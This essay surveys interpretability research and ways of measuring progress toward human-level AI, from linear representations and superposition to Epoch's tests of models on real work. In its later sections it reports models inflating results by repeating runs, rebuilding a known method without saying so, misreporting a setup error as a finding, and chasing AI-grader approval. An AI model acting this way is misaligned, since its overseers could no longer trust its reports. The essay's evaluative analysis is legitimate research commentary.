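The best-known regularity comes from word vectors, which are lists of numbers that stand for words. With two numbers instead of hundreds, "man" might be (1, 1), "woman" (1, 3) and "king" (4, 1). The step from "man" to "woman" is (0, 2), and adding it to "king" gives (4, 3), which should be close to "queen". Real word vectors don't always fit this pattern. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, scored 75% on one test of such analogies and under 30% on a larger one.

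The strong version of the hypothesis is that networks represent all their features as directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls a version of this claim "almost certainly false" for transformer language models. The weak version, that networks represent some features this way, is true but almost impossible to refute, because a defender can reply that the claim never covered the feature offered as a counterexample.

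Researchers also use the same name for different claims. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes three of them. The first is that a straight boundary separates, for example, pictures of three things from pictures of four. The second is that the concept has a consistent direction, so the same step turns three into four in any picture. The third is that the vectors for simple concepts, such as "three" and "apple", add up to the vector for their combination. A probe establishes only the first claim, but controlling a network usually requires the second.

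Lee and colleagues want researchers to name the model, the place inside it, the feature and the data, and to say whether the network uses the direction that encodes the feature or merely contains it. Hao and Linzen's result about subject number in BERT meets that standard, but a claim about one feature in one layer of one model gives no basis for predicting anything about another model.

The best attempt at prediction described in the survey comes from Merullo and colleagues. They tested whether one fixed linear calculation, a weighted sum plus a constant, could turn a model's activity for one half of a relation into its activity for the other, such as a country into its capital. It worked for relations whose two halves often occur together in the training text. It failed for those whose halves occur together less often, such as companies and their chief executives, although earlier work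 had found that models learn that relation well. The training text therefore supports a reasonable guess about which relations will be linear, but the guess rests on a correlation in two models, and nobody has shown that frequency is the cause.

Theorists have proved that training encourages linear structure in a language model's last layer, just before it outputs a word. But experiments usually find the clearest directions in the middle layers, and nobody knows why.

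Directions give researchers some control. In 2024, Anthropic researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. When they increased the activity along that direction, the model kept bringing up the bridge. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors* concludes that such methods work for some concepts over a useful range and fail for many others.

A plain sum of concept vectors is also the same for "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes the hypothesis as such a sum and relates it to work on roles and fillers. Directions can at most be components of a network's structured thoughts.

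### More features than dimensions

A space with two dimensions has room for only two directions at right angles. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can nevertheless store more features than they have dimensions, which they called superposition. Their network squeezes a list of feature values x into a shorter list h and then tries to recover the original:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

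Wᵀh measures how far h points along each feature's direction, b is a learned correction, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With five features and two dimensions, the network stored only the two most important features when features were common, but stored all five when they were rare, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

Suppose the five directions, A to E, have length 1 and are 72° apart. A then overlaps with its neighbours B and E by 0.31 and with C and D by −0.81. Let the correction be −0.31:

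| Features present | Readings for A, B, C, D, E | After the correction and ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| A and C | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

When A occurs alone, the network recovers it at somewhat reduced strength. When A and C occur together, the network recovers neither and instead outputs B, which is absent. If each feature is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, A coincides with C or D in only about 2% of its appearances. Representing three extra features is worth an error that rare.

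Superposition could explain why single neurons in large networks often respond to several unrelated things. A neuron that measured only the component along A would also respond weakly to B and E. However, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that neurons can also respond to several features when the features' directions are all at right angles to each other, if those directions don't line up with the neurons.

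*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features a network can store can grow exponentially with its number of neurons. The tighter limit is on how many features it can use at once. According to Shi and colleagues, reading all the active features with weighted sums requires a number of dimensions that grows nearly with the square of the number of active features. A more elaborate method, which searches for the combination of features that best explains the activity, requires a number that grows only roughly in proportion. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 100 simultaneous features would require 10,000 dimensions with the first method and 100 with the second.

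Superposition may also explain why language models improve so steadily with size. A model has to represent more than fifty thousand word pieces, and many more ideas, in at most a few thousand dimensions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) proposes that a model's error falls along a smooth curve as the model grows because the resulting interference shrinks. Random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so doubling the number of dimensions halves this kind of interference. Researchers can test this prediction on future models, but it concerns how well a model represents things overall, not how it represents any one of them. Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear" what would carry over from their small networks to real ones.

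### Disappointment with sparse autoencoders

If features are in superposition, researchers have to find the features' directions before they can interpret a network. Their main tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a much longer list of numbers, almost all zeros, and then rebuilds the activation from the nonzero entries. For the pentagon, it should turn two numbers into five, one for each of A to E. The Anthropic team used this method to find the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

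Results from autoencoders have been hard to trust. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which an autoencoder's directions could barely move from their random starting values. It still scored close to a fully trained one on several standard evaluations, so a good score is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features. Autoencoders can also split one feature into several. Anthropic says it has learned a great deal from these tools, but that their outputs "don't speak for themselves", which is one reason it trained models to describe activity in words.

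AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* is more pessimistic, arguing that a huge model may contain no process simple enough for people to grasp. That may be true of a model as a whole, but Hao and Linzen's result shows that researchers can understand at least some parts. The disappointing experiments are stronger evidence against the tool than against superposition. They also leave open the possibility, raised in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, that a network computes with directions that match no human concept. The linear hypothesis would then be true but of little help to anyone trying to interpret the network.

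### Circles, spirals and onions

Several of the counterexamples to the strong linear hypothesis have regular shapes. Lee and colleagues list studies which found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year on circles, and that GPT-J and Llama 3 use a spiral to represent the numbers they add. A spiral can record both a number's size and its place in a repeating cycle, such as its last digit.

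A circle isn't a direction, because no single vector leads from each day of the week to the next. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), then Tuesday is at about (0.62, 0.78), and the step between them is (−0.38, 0.78). The step from Thursday to Friday is (0, −0.87), which points in a different direction. A rotation by 51.4°, however, gives the next day from any starting day. A probe could miss the circular structure, because a straight line can separate any one day from the other six.

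Elhage and colleagues had already noted that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one calls a feature. A circle of days lies in a plane, so two directions are enough to describe it. But neither direction stands for a day, and the description leaves out the most useful fact, how to get from one day to the next.

These findings suggest a better rule, that a representation takes the shape of whatever it represents. Something that repeats would form a circle, and something that runs from low to high would form a line. The rule has some support outside language models, from the network that adds hours by moving round a circle and from people's judgements of colour. The psychologist Roger Shepard found that arranging colours on a map, with those people judge more similar placed closer together, produces the colour wheel.

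The rule also has exceptions that nobody predicted. Some networks store dates and latitudes along straight lines, but one study found that recurrent networks stored a word's position in a list, which is also ordered, in concentric layers, with each position at a different distance from the centre. Until someone can say which ordered things are stored along lines and which in layers, the rule will explain shapes better than it predicts them.

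### Do all networks converge?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that capable networks are converging on the same representation of the world, even when some learn from text and others from pictures. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. To test it, researchers give captioned pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model, then measure whether pictures that the first model represents as similar have captions that the second represents as similar.

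*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that common similarity measures rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. Representations with more dimensions match better by chance. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 chances of a lucky match, and two with 40 layers each give 1,600.

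To correct for luck, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and noted the score τ that only 5% of shuffles exceeded. The corrected score is

(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if the observed score is below τ. A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.5 if τ is 0.2, but only 0.2 if τ is 0.5.

They tested 204 pairs of models on 1,024 captioned pictures. With a standard measure that compares the whole arrangement of items, the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. A second measure takes the ten nearest neighbours of each picture in one model and checks how many are also among the ten nearest in the other. With this measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Unrelated models share about 1% of neighbours by chance, however wide the models are.

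So as models improve, their representations become more alike in which things are close to each other, but not in how close they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) likewise concludes that relations converge more than distances. The reason for this is unsettled, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports no consensus on what the models are converging to. One explanation is that the models represent the same world. Another is that people took the pictures and wrote the text, so the models may reflect the same human interests and habits of description.

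Convergence between models and people also has limits. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared language models with human ratings of about 4,400 words. The models recovered the features of concepts that have little to do with the senses or movement, but not the sensory and motor features.

### Sixty-six dimensions of everyday objects

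The most detailed comparison between people and models uses a task in which a person sees three objects and picks the odd one out. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) explains why the third object matters. People might pair tomato and milk if the third object is a table, since both are food, but perhaps not if it is wine, since milk and wine are both drinks.

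The analysis gives each object a score of zero or more on a small number of dimensions. The similarity s of two objects is the sum of the products of their scores. When people choose the odd one out of three objects, the chance that they group a given two together is proportional to eˢ. Suppose the dimensions are food, drink and furniture, with tomato at (2, 0, 0), milk at (1.5, 1.5, 0), wine at (1, 2, 0) and a table at (0, 0, 2). Given tomato, milk and the table, people would choose the table as the odd one out 91% of the time. If wine replaced the table, they would choose tomato 77% of the time. The method infers the scores from millions of such choices.

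*Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) reports that 12,340 people made 4.7 million judgements of 1,854 objects. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024), Du, Fu and colleagues collected 4.7 million judgements of the same objects from models. The final version appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025. The models were ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, according to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026). The models' choices could be summarised by 66 dimensions, most of which people could interpret, such as whether something is an animal. The results resembled those from people and matched activity in brain areas that respond strongly to faces, bodies and places.

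The compression is impressive. The 1,854 objects can form more than a billion groups of three, and about 122,000 scores are enough to predict many of the models' choices. But the scores come from those choices, not from the models' internal activity, so the study doesn't show that either model contains or uses 66 corresponding internal states. Both models also learned from enormous amounts of human writing, in which people often group foods with foods.

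The number of dimensions, 66, also should not be treated as a fixed property of the mind, because it depends on the objects, the amount of data and how strongly the method favours short lists. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists labels for the human dimensions, and several combine two ideas, such as "wood-related or brown" and "tools or elongated". These look more like convenient summaries than basic units of thought. The paper uses the dimensions to align multimodal models more closely with people, and this approach could eventually test whether the dimensions help a system learn.

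### Abstract and reusable codes in brains

Brain recordings show that abstract codes exist. In 2005, neuroscientists led by Rodrigo Quian Quiroga reported a neuron in one patient that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to her written name. The written name looks nothing like the pictures, so the neuron was responding to her identity rather than to a particular image.

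*Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (Rao, Sathish and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence on a larger scale. In the visual system, areas further from the eyes represent increasingly abstract features. Many of the areas active when someone sees a thing are also active when they imagine it, so the brain seems to reuse one code for both. The place cells that trace a route a mouse has never run are another case of reuse.

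Rao and colleagues explain much of this with predictive coding, the theory that each level of the brain predicts the activity of the level below and receives only the errors in return. Researchers have found neurons in the visual and auditory cortex that respond to predictions or to errors. Language models also learn by predicting, so the theory could apply to both brains and models. But it describes how a system learns and updates its beliefs, not what form a concept takes or whether brains and networks combine concepts in the same way.

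### Are human concepts vectors?

In *Why concepts are (probably) vectors*, Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues argue that a human concept takes the form of a point in a space with perhaps thousands or millions of dimensions, and that it gets its meaning from its relations to other points and its role in mental processes.

The main argument is that vectors can do everything psychologists want from concepts. People accept "a robin is a bird" faster than "a goose is a bird", which makes sense if the vector for "robin" is closer to the vector for "bird". Some concepts with strict definitions, such as "even number", are also graded in this way. Other concepts are relations, such as "cause", and methods like Smolensky's tensor products can assign lightning to the role of cause and fire to the role of effect. Vectors can handle both degrees and roles, while symbols have trouble with degrees and simple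 networks have trouble with roles.

Piantadosi and colleagues admit that no existing model is necessarily the right one, and that adding and subtracting word vectors is a poor account of how people make analogies. A more basic difficulty is that the theory rules out very little. They point out that vectors can encode logic, trees and even complete programming languages, but a format that can hold anything doesn't predict what psychologists will find in a particular mind. A rule for which vectors people use and which operations they apply to them would be informative, but Piantadosi and colleagues do not claim to have one.

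### Right answers from a disordered network

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, argue that a network can perform perfectly yet contain hardly any regularity. Their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. A small network drew each picture by turning the coordinates of each point into a colour. Since the only input is a position, one can also draw each neuron's response as a picture.

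Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that had the same layout and drew the same skull. People had bred the first, and the researchers trained the second by ordinary gradient descent to reproduce the first one's picture. The bred network represented the skull's left-right symmetry in its early layers and had separate neurons for the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained network's internal representation was a patchwork that became symmetrical only at the output. Changing a single weight in the bred network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, whereas similar changes in the trained one only distorted the picture.

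They call the patchwork a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network handles one idea, such as symmetry, separately in several places, and entangled because things that should be independent affect each other. The opposite is a unified factored representation. Their evidence from language models is thin. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but got the same sum wrong every time when the items were chickens, ducks and geese. That suggests separate mechanisms for adding different things, although nobody examined the model's internals to check, and newer models make far fewer such mistakes.

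The comparison is also somewhat biased against gradient descent. Visitors to Picbreeder kept choosing networks whose small random changes led to interesting new pictures, so breeding favoured the property that Kumar and colleagues then measured. The trained network only had to copy one picture and gained nothing from sharing. Sharing is more useful to networks with more varied training, and Chawla and colleagues' networks did share, using one board for two games. Llama is somewhere in between, since it uses the same heads for roles in some kinds of puzzle and largely different ones in others.

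Two papers from November 2026 give the idea more weight by showing that unified representations can be useful. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, studied the well-known problem that learning something new often damages what a network knew before. One task was to draw a V, the graph of y = |x|. They repeatedly retrained networks on the right half only, first towards a steeper V and then back. In a unified network, one weight sets the slope of both halves, so the left half changes with the right. In ordinary networks, the left half became distorted, although nothing in the new data contradicted it. The advantage disappeared if the new slope was too far from the old one.

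*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to encourage regular representations during training. The researchers train a second network to compress the activity of the first, and reward the first for activity that is easy to compress. They tried this on division with numbers that wrap around at 97. An ordinary transformer learned its training examples in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to solve new ones. With the second network, the typical run solved new ones in about a twelfth as many steps. That count excludes training the second network, and both papers concern tiny problems. But the researchers formed a view about what makes a representation good, built it into training and got a network that learned better.

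### How the candidates score

| Candidate | Prediction | Control | Learning | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts as directions | partly, for common relations | partly, for some concepts | not shown | partly, in many networks |
| Superposition | partly, for the effect of size | little | not shown | unknown in brains |
| Shape follows subject | partly, for things that repeat | little evidence | not shown | partly, including human colour judgements |
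| Shared neighbours | partly, for capable models | no | not shown | partly, across text, images and video |
| Dimensions of objects | partly, for new choices among the same objects | no | first attempts | partly, in people and two models |
| Concepts as vectors | no, it rules out too little | no | no | possible |
| Unified representations | partly, for forgetting | yes, in tiny networks | yes, in tiny networks | unknown |

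The regularities found so far are real discoveries, but they do not yet amount to a qualitative advance. No candidate passes all four tests, and the only clear passes come from networks far smaller than any in practical use.

Directions are the strongest candidate for an exception. They appear in networks of many designs, and researchers have used them to change verbs, board positions and topics of conversation. Four tests are arguably too many for such a young science. Useful rules often have exceptions, but these are much less of a problem when researchers know where to expect them. Researchers who want to steer a new model still have to find the direction by trial and error, as they would without a theory.

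The most promising findings are therefore those that connect a representation to its causes. Merullo and colleagues linked linear relations to how often two things appear together in the training text, and Li and Webb found that varied data lead small networks to develop abstract roles. Both results are narrow, but researchers could use rules of this kind to predict from the data which representations a network will develop, before training it.

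## How progress toward human-level AI could be judged

A rule that predicted how networks represent things would not show how close AI is to doing the full range of human intellectual work. Dietrich and colleagues complain that researchers can recognise failures to reach human level but have no agreed criteria for success. Some researchers judge a system by the jobs it can do, others by its scores on a range of abilities or by how fast it learns. They can also look for evidence inside the system.

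### The employment test

Nils Nilsson's employment test judges machines by whether they can do paid work. How demanding the test is depends heavily on its wording. Dietrich and colleagues describe the goal as doing every job that people are paid to do. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes Nilsson's 2005 article as referring to "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay". If every job consisted of ten tasks, a system that could do nine of them in each job could do 90% of all tasks but still couldn't do any job in full.

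Nilsson's lecture slides on the employment test list sample jobs including receptionist, financial examiner, programmer, housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper. Because some of these jobs require physical work, a machine without a body could do all kinds of intellectual work and still fail. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) ranks the test as harder than making coffee in a stranger's kitchen or earning a university degree.

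The test measures what most people mean by "human-level", but it gives little warning, because a system gets no credit until it can do a whole job. It also doesn't show why a system fails. And a job can disappear even though no machine has learned to do it the way people did. Ernest Davis points out, in a chapter for the OECD, that a new technology often transforms the whole process it becomes part of. A dishwasher, for example, cleans plates but can't use a sponge.

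A company could game the test by writing a separate program for each job. To rule this out, Nilsson argued for a single system that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. A company could also call a job automated while its staff quietly corrected the results. The Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance projects, guards against this. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare each piece of AI work with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well.

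A narrower definition of general intelligence also makes the test easier. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* calls Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" a general intelligence. It defines general intelligence as an AI that is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and acknowledges that this leaves out most actual jobs.

### Profiles of abilities

Adams and colleagues, including Joscha Bach, preferred to map the abilities behind human work. They listed 14 areas, such as perception, memory, planning, reasoning and social interaction. They described seven scenarios for testing these abilities, among them learning unfamiliar video games, attending a preschool and retelling a film in words. They would count it as interesting progress if a system did well, in several scenarios, on tasks covering a quarter of the areas. Covering half would be very substantial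 progress, and covering 90% would mean the system was close to human-level AI.

Covering 90% of the 14 areas means covering 13 of them. Which one is missing matters a great deal, because a system without memory would be a poor accountant however well it did in the other 13.

The group also adopted a list of design requirements for a system, one of which was to "realize a symbol system". That requirement assumes an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's dispute with the connectionists. A network might do all human work with approximate roles and still fail the requirement, which would be absurd. Adams and colleagues accept that their lists are probably neither necessary nor sufficient for human-level AI.

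In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and a large group of colleagues proposed a more precise profile. They defined artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They used a standard theory of human intelligence to choose ten abilities, each weighted at 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 did very well at mathematics and at reading and writing, but scored zero for storing long-term memories. Both models are now old, so their scores are of little use for judging current systems, but researchers can still use the profile to decide where to look for weaknesses.

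The total can hide those weaknesses. A system with full marks for nine abilities and none for long-term memory would score 90%, yet it would forget every client by the next morning unless it kept notes. The lowest score in a profile may therefore be a better measure of readiness for work than the average.

More generally, Davis argues that human tests assume a test taker who shares the basic features of human intelligence. A person who can define difficult words can almost certainly follow a conversation, so a vocabulary test is a reasonable shortcut. An AI's abilities may not be linked in the same way. Developers can also train a model on the kinds of question a profile uses, or combine narrow programs behind a switch that picks the right one for each task. Adams and colleagues recognized the danger of combining programs this way, and hoped that broad tasks in unfamiliar settings would make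 it impractical.

### Speed of learning

François Chollet proposed to counter such tricks by measuring how efficiently a system learns. A decade earlier, participants in a workshop on human-level AI had also worried that good behaviour may reflect clever engineering of a system's built-in knowledge more than the system itself. Laird, Wray and colleagues report this concern in *Claims and Challenges in Evaluating Human-Level Intelligent Systems* and suggest measuring how much extra knowledge, training or redesign a system needs for each new task.

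Suppose two AI bookkeepers become equally accurate on a new tax form, one after 5 worked examples and the other after 5,000. A test of final accuracy can't distinguish them. The difference may not matter to a firm that processes a million such forms, but it does to one with six clients, which will never have 5,000 examples.

How fast a system learns is a poor measure of what it can already do. A fast learner that starts with almost no knowledge might need years of teaching before it is useful. Practice on similar tasks can also make a system seem to learn faster than it does, so even GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 may overstate how fast it learns.

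### Evidence from inside the system

Evidence about a network's internal representations can help when test scores are ambiguous. The chess networks almost always made legal moves in ordinary games, but those moves were only weakly linked to an internal representation of the board, which was a reason to expect errors in unusual positions.

But a system can have a good mechanism and still be unable to do a person's job. BERT uses a representation of whether a subject is singular or plural, for example, but it can't run an office. No one has a list of the internal states an AI would need to replace an accountant. The strongest internal evidence would be a regularity that passed the tests of prediction, control, learning and generality, but none has passed all four yet.

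Developers could game internal evidence too. If they rewarded a model for activity that a probe classifies as "checking my work", the model might learn to produce that activity without checking anything. An intervention, in which researchers change the activity and see whether the model's checking changes, would be harder to game.

Laird and colleagues also distinguish between claims that a design is sufficient for some ability and claims that it is necessary. A working system shows that its design is sufficient. If disabling one of its components removes the ability, that system needs the component, but a different system might not. Internal evidence can therefore support, but not prove, the claim that human-level AI needs roles or world models. The support is stronger if systems with many different designs depend on them.

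### Davis's tests, seven years later

In the 2019 conversation with AI Impacts, Davis said he would be impressed by a system that answered every one of a set of science questions designed to be easy for people and hard for computers. He said the same of a program that could read a simple story, or watch a film, and answer questions about it.

Davis's science questions depend on facts too obvious for most people to write down. One is whether a boy who has accidentally poured a little bleach into his milk can safely drink the milk if he is careful not to swallow any of the bleach. Current language models answer such questions easily, but Davis asked for a perfect score on the whole set. Models can also answer questions about stories, including entire novels, so they have clearly passed that test.

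Progress on understanding film is less clear. In February 2024, Google showed its Gemini 1.5 Pro model answering questions about a 44-minute silent Buster Keaton film. This counts as a partial success, because the company chose the questions, and finding an object on the screen is easier than explaining why a character is lying.

In 2019, a correct answer to the bleach question would have been good evidence of common sense, because no known shortcut could reliably produce one. It is weaker evidence from a model trained on trillions of words, which may well have included Davis's published questions. A better test changes the facts, for example by having the boy put a sealed bottle of milk in a bucket of bleach, in which case the milk is still safe. The best models of mid-2025 often failed trivial versions of well-known puzzles. A system that kept getting new variations right would have usable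 knowledge of liquids and containers, which is much of what Davis meant by a commonsense understanding of the world.

Passing Davis's tests doesn't show that researchers have closed the other gaps he named, in representing meaning and in the theory of learning. But his forecast was about what machines would do, and progress on his tests has been enough to justify a forecast of much less than 50 years.

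### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

Easy questions no longer distinguish the best models from people, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. One response is to test models on real work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested six models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They graded the models against the standards Epoch uses for employees, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

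The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Epoch would have rejected each of those pieces of work or sent it back for changes. Hong and colleagues warn that this score doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, since they may have met the easier requirements first. Small weaknesses also add up. A model with an independent 95% chance of meeting each of a task's 20 requirements would meet them all only 36% of the time.

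The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended work. Even after seeing many examples of Epoch's graphics, Fable 5.1 produced a chart so crowded that it was hard to read. But it was good enough at routine charts that Epoch removed that task from the test and now partly automates it. Because Epoch removes tasks that models master, the average could stay at 65% even as models took over more work.

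In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the newer models tested met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 was 17 points higher, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

In OpenAI's own figures, by contrast, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The results may differ only because the tests cover different tasks. Grading may also matter, since Epoch graded by hand and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds Astra very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly.

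The choice of criterion can make an even bigger difference. A commenter on the article by Hong and colleagues pointed out that GPT-5, which scored 57% or 58% on the profile of ten abilities, had automated only 1.7% of the 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety says the newest models automate substantially more of them.

### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises Epoch's other study, which tested whether models could make a discovery. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol a strong existing method for the later stages of training a language model and asked each to invent a better one. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics chip time and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-invented method in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes.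 Neither model had seen the paper that introduced SDPO.

A model's score was the share of SDPO's improvement over the old method that its own method achieved. If the old method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, a new method that scored 51.5 would get 15%. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35%. But its method made training much slower, and some of the gain was due to chance. After correcting for both, Epoch put the figure at 15%, and even that improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

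Both models had made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs. Scores vary randomly between runs, so the best of several will look good even if the method does nothing. If scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the true level. The models' reasoning showed that they knew this. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's omitted them.

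Newer models had probably been trained on text about SDPO, so they only had to implement a known idea. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by rebuilding part of SDPO, without disclosing it. Fable 5.1 started to build it but abandoned the attempt after several experiments gave poor results. Neither matched the original, so implementing the idea was also an obstacle.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports similar problems in another experiment. Researchers gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars to answer them. The papers' authors rejected both results. They knew they were judging AI work and may have preferred their own approaches, but the agents' logs also show clear mistakes. The agents abandoned their most ambitious goals on the first day and stopped with more than half of one budget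 unspent.

These results will probably be out of date soon. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

### A missing capacity or poor judgement?

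In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. It set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

Astra may have lacked a causal model of the experiment that included its own settings as a possible cause. Or it may have been able to represent the mistake but not looked for it. A researcher could test which explanation is right by giving the same model the settings and results in a new session and asking what had gone wrong. If it immediately identified the limit as the cause, it would have the necessary knowledge, and the original failure would be one of judgement.

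The research agents provide some evidence of this kind. They used AI tools to review their drafts, and the reviews raised many of the objections that human experts later made. Part of the system could therefore represent the problems, but the agents mostly added caveats and kept to their plans. Fable 5 likewise represented the fact that its repeated runs were misleading. A better world model would not have fixed the problem, but different training might have, if the original training rewarded good scores more than honest ones.

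Poor memory is a plausible cause of other failures. An agent that works for days has to keep track of its budget, what it has tried and why it gave up on an idea. GPT-5.6 Sol looked much worse at the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 when the software kept deleting its reasoning. But the research agents could check how much they had spent, and they ignored explicit instructions about how to use their time, so forgetting can't explain all of their failures.

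The crowded chart is the best candidate for a missing representational capacity. Epoch's designers had given many examples of what they wanted, and the model had to find what those examples shared. Hong and colleagues list picking up patterns from examples among the things models did worse. Even here, the model might have recognised a cleaner chart as better if it had seen the two side by side. But Hong found in November that models preferred their own output to better human work, which suggests that some would not have recognised the cleaner chart as better.

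The failures seem to come more from poor judgement than from a lack of roles, abstractions or world models. This conclusion is tentative because nobody has looked inside these models while they made the mistakes.

### How an internal finding could change a forecast

Examining an AI's internal representations could matter to a forecaster who wants to estimate, for example, the chance that an AI will meet Epoch's employee standard on all its tasks within three years. Every number in this example is an assumption to show the method.

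The forecaster considers two explanations for today's failures. Either models have the representations they need but often don't use them, which has a probability of 60%, or they lack the representations, which has a probability of 40%. If the problem is use, the chance of success within three years is 80%. If the representations are missing, it is 30%. The forecast is therefore

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60.

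Researchers then study models that are making mistakes like Astra's. They find an internal state that represents "my own settings caused this", and when they strengthen it, the models correct their reports. The forecaster thinks this finding had a 70% chance of turning up if the problem is use, and a 10% chance if the representations are missing. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the problem is use becomes

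(0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.42 / 0.46 ≈ 0.91,

and the forecast rises to 0.91 × 0.8 + 0.09 × 0.3, or about 76%.

Other results would have moved it differently:

| Result | Chance if the problem is use | Chance if representations are missing | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthening the state corrects the reports | 70% | 10% | 76% |
| The same search finds no such state | 30% | 90% | 47% |
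| A probe can read the state, but nobody intervenes | 90% | 60% | 65% |

The probe result barely changes the forecast, because probes can often read information that a network doesn't use. The intervention result changes it more, because that result would be unlikely if the network lacked the representations.

The finding matters only if the two explanations lead to different predictions. Someone who expects further training to supply missing representations as quickly as it improves judgement would put the chance of success at 80% under either explanation, so learning which one is right would not change the forecast. Someone who agrees with Bach that people must first understand the missing representations might put the chance at 5% if they are missing. That person's forecast would start at 50% and rise to about 73% after the successful intervention.
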